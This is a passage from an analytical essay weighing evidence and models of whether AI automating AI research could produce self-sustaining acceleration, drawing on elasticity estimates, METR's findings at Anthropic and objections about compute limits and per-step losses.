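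Gains can therefore compound while people are still involved, as long as their share of the work keeps shrinking. If that share stops shrinking at 5%, perhaps because people keep choosing the research directions, research can never be more than 20 times as fast as before. Once it reaches that speed, growth slows again as improvements become harder to find. Chan and colleagues cite a related result by Davidson and three economists that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks.

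### Measuring the loop that exists now

Full automation hasn't happened, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is already. They use elasticities, which give the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. The main loop runs from better algorithms to more capable models, and from those models back to better algorithms. Its strength is a product:

returns to research × effect of capabilities on research effort × effect of algorithms on capabilities

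If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. Because the links are multiplied together, a strong link can't make up for one that is close to zero.

They put the returns to research at about 1. For the effect of algorithms on capabilities they use 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The third factor, the effect of capabilities on research effort, is the hardest to measure. For the product of the three to reach 1, each extra ECI point must raise research productivity by about 15%, so that 4.5 points roughly double it.

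Their best evidence on that link comes from Anthropic. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, the company's models gained 16 ECI points. If the models had no effect on productivity at the start and quadrupled it by the end, as staff reported for Mythos Preview, each point raised productivity by about 9%. At that rate, 4.5 points would raise research effort by 48% instead of doubling it. The product would be a little under 0.6.

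Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. The fourfold figure probably exaggerates the benefit, so the true product may be lower. But an average over 16 points understates the current strength if recent models help more per point than earlier ones did. The calculation also leaves out the revenue from better models, which pays for more chips and data. These slower loops could push the total above 1 even if the software loop stays below it.

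The software loop could also become strong without AI improving much at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities useful for improving algorithms from the broad ones useful in the wider economy, and the loop needs only the narrow ones. A model could keep getting better at optimising code and solving mathematical problems, where it can check its own work, while improving only slowly in messier fields.

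Even within AI research, gains in one kind of work may soon level off. By the logic of Amdahl's law, if two training steps use equal resources and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, training as a whole becomes less than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", with the largest gains where checking results takes few resources. They give architecture as an example of work where checking takes many. If AI can speed up everything except the search for new architectures, that search will eventually limit the rest.

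### What METR's findings change

Cunningham and colleagues published their estimate in September 2026, before METR's assessment of Anthropic. That assessment is better evidence that AI speeds up research than the surveys Cunningham and colleagues had to use. But self-sustaining acceleration means that progress speeds up with staff and chips held constant, and Anthropic had increased both.

The staff polls don't imply a stronger loop either. Reported uplift rose from about fivefold in June to about twelvefold in October. At METR's rate of 29 points a year, Anthropic's index would have risen about 10 points in those four months, so each point again corresponded to an increase of about 9% in reported uplift.

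METR's estimate for the company as a whole suggests a weaker loop. If AI's additional help made progress 1.6 times as fast and λ is 0.6, that help was equivalent to 2.2 times as much research effort. The index rose 29 points that year, so the gain was less than 3% per point. METR thinks AI's contribution has grown, but even if all of it came in the last 10 points, the gain would be about 8% per point. These figures are rough, because they mix two versions of the index and assume a value for λ, but both are well below 15%.

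If the gains were compounding strongly, Anthropic's scores since October 2025 should curve above the straight line METR fitted to them. METR saw some signs of a further rise, but a year of data is too little to distinguish a gentle curve from a straight line.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows that the pace of progress alone can't establish whether the gains compound. In his model, more chips or staff can speed up progress without affecting whether it compounds. Compounding progress may also be too slow at first to tell apart from ordinary growth. To find out, a laboratory would have to measure how much each new model raises the productivity of research on the next one. Anthropic and OpenAI could estimate this by giving similar teams the same computing budget but successive models.

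### Gains that depend on more compute

Much of the measured progress up to 2023 came from innovations whose advantage grew with training compute. If such gains stop when compute is fixed, past progress is a poor guide to a software-only intelligence explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this, in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by either T or the quality of the algorithms, A, whichever is smaller. If T is 100, capability rises from 100 to 10,000 as A improves from 1 to 100, then stops rising. AI researchers could keep inventing better algorithms, but none would help until the laboratory had more chips.

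The historical figures suggest a milder effect. Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 13 months on a fixed budget and every 7 months as budgets grew. If the returns to research fall in proportion, the value of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use becomes about 0.54. Each ECI point would then have to add about 29% to research productivity instead of 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. A laboratory with a fixed budget would have a reason to look for methods that use the budget better, as university researchers with few chips already do. But research on a fixed budget would then differ from most past research at the leading companies, so those companies' record is weak evidence of how productive such research would be.

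Forethought argues that scale dependence could even make an explosion more likely, depending on when automation arrives, because each increase in compute makes possible new improvements that were useless or undetectable at smaller scales. If AI took over the research soon after a large increase, people would have barely explored these improvements. An explosion that began at 10^32 operations might find many algorithms that nobody could have discovered at 10^27. This is possible, but nobody can know how many improvements there are before looking for them, so the argument justifies more uncertainty about r, not a higher estimate.

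### Ideas that get harder to find

Another objection is that research always runs into diminishing returns. Studies of agriculture, drug development and computer chips have found that steady progress takes ever more researchers. The growth model already includes this effect as β, so the objection succeeds only if β is large compared with λ. Eth and Davidson estimate that computing hardware has historically had an r of about 7, even though chip research needed more and more people.

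Automation would change how fast the research workforce can grow. According to Chan and colleagues, the current pace of efficiency gains could expand a fully automated workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. AI research could therefore accelerate even with a β that held human research to a steady pace.

But current agents may face steeper diminishing returns than people do. In July 2026 METR compared the cost of using agents to speed up the training of a small language model with the cost of using people. Interviews with the human contributors suggested that each 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, then stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars per run. The curve for the agents comes from a single run, but if the pattern is general,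 a laboratory that runs more copies of the same model will soon gain little from doing so, and λ for agents is low.

A better AI model might find improvements that its predecessor missed, which would start the process again. The loop would then depend on each model being more capable than the last, not just cheaper to run. The simplest version of the growth model can't represent this because it treats a better AI researcher as equivalent to more copies of the old one.

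The returns to research must eventually fall to zero, because a fixed set of chips can do only so much. Eth and Davidson see no reason why that limit should lie just above human ability, though r could fall below 1 long before research reaches the limit. They add that an explosion is more likely if full automation arrives soon, because r will have had less time to fall.

### Losses at each step

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert objects that self-improvement loses something at each step. A more capable model raises research productivity by less than its test scores suggest, and only part of the extra research reaches the next model. These losses may explain part of the gap at Anthropic between the uplift that staff report and how fast its models improve.

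Burtsev's model gives a way to test how much these losses matter. It compares the gain that survives with the increase in difficulty:

reproduction number = (potential gain × share that survives) / increase in difficulty

Suppose a better model could raise research productivity by 15%, while its successor is 10% harder to improve. If 80% of the gain survives, productivity rises by 12% and the reproduction number is 1.2, so improvements build on one another. If only 60% survives, productivity rises by 9% and the number is 0.9, so the effect of each improvement dies away. Losses stop the compounding only if they are large enough, so Lambert's objection needs a measurement of their size, which no laboratory has published.

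Having people in the loop doesn't necessarily increase the losses. Burtsev points out that a laboratory can keep most of the gain if its staff check and use the AI's work efficiently, while a fully autonomous system can waste most of it if its results fail their tests. The share a laboratory keeps may fall as agents produce more. At Anthropic, people already can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. If AI reviewers let bad changes through, the laboratory will lose part of the gain later, when the next model turns out worse than expected.

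Even when the reproduction number is above 1, the time between models limits how fast the gains compound. In Burtsev's model, the effect of an improvement is multiplied by at most the reproduction number in each cycle. If that number is 1.2, the effect can grow by at most 44% a year with a new model every six months, and can about double with one every three months. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can now take three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that a laboratory could use part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. With a 30-fold gain, for example, it could cut the training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model.

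Companies also learn from one another, so some of what one laboratory fails to use may help its competitors. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's. Neither could sustain the loop alone, but together they reach 1.1. Most current estimates are based on a single company, so they would leave out this effect.
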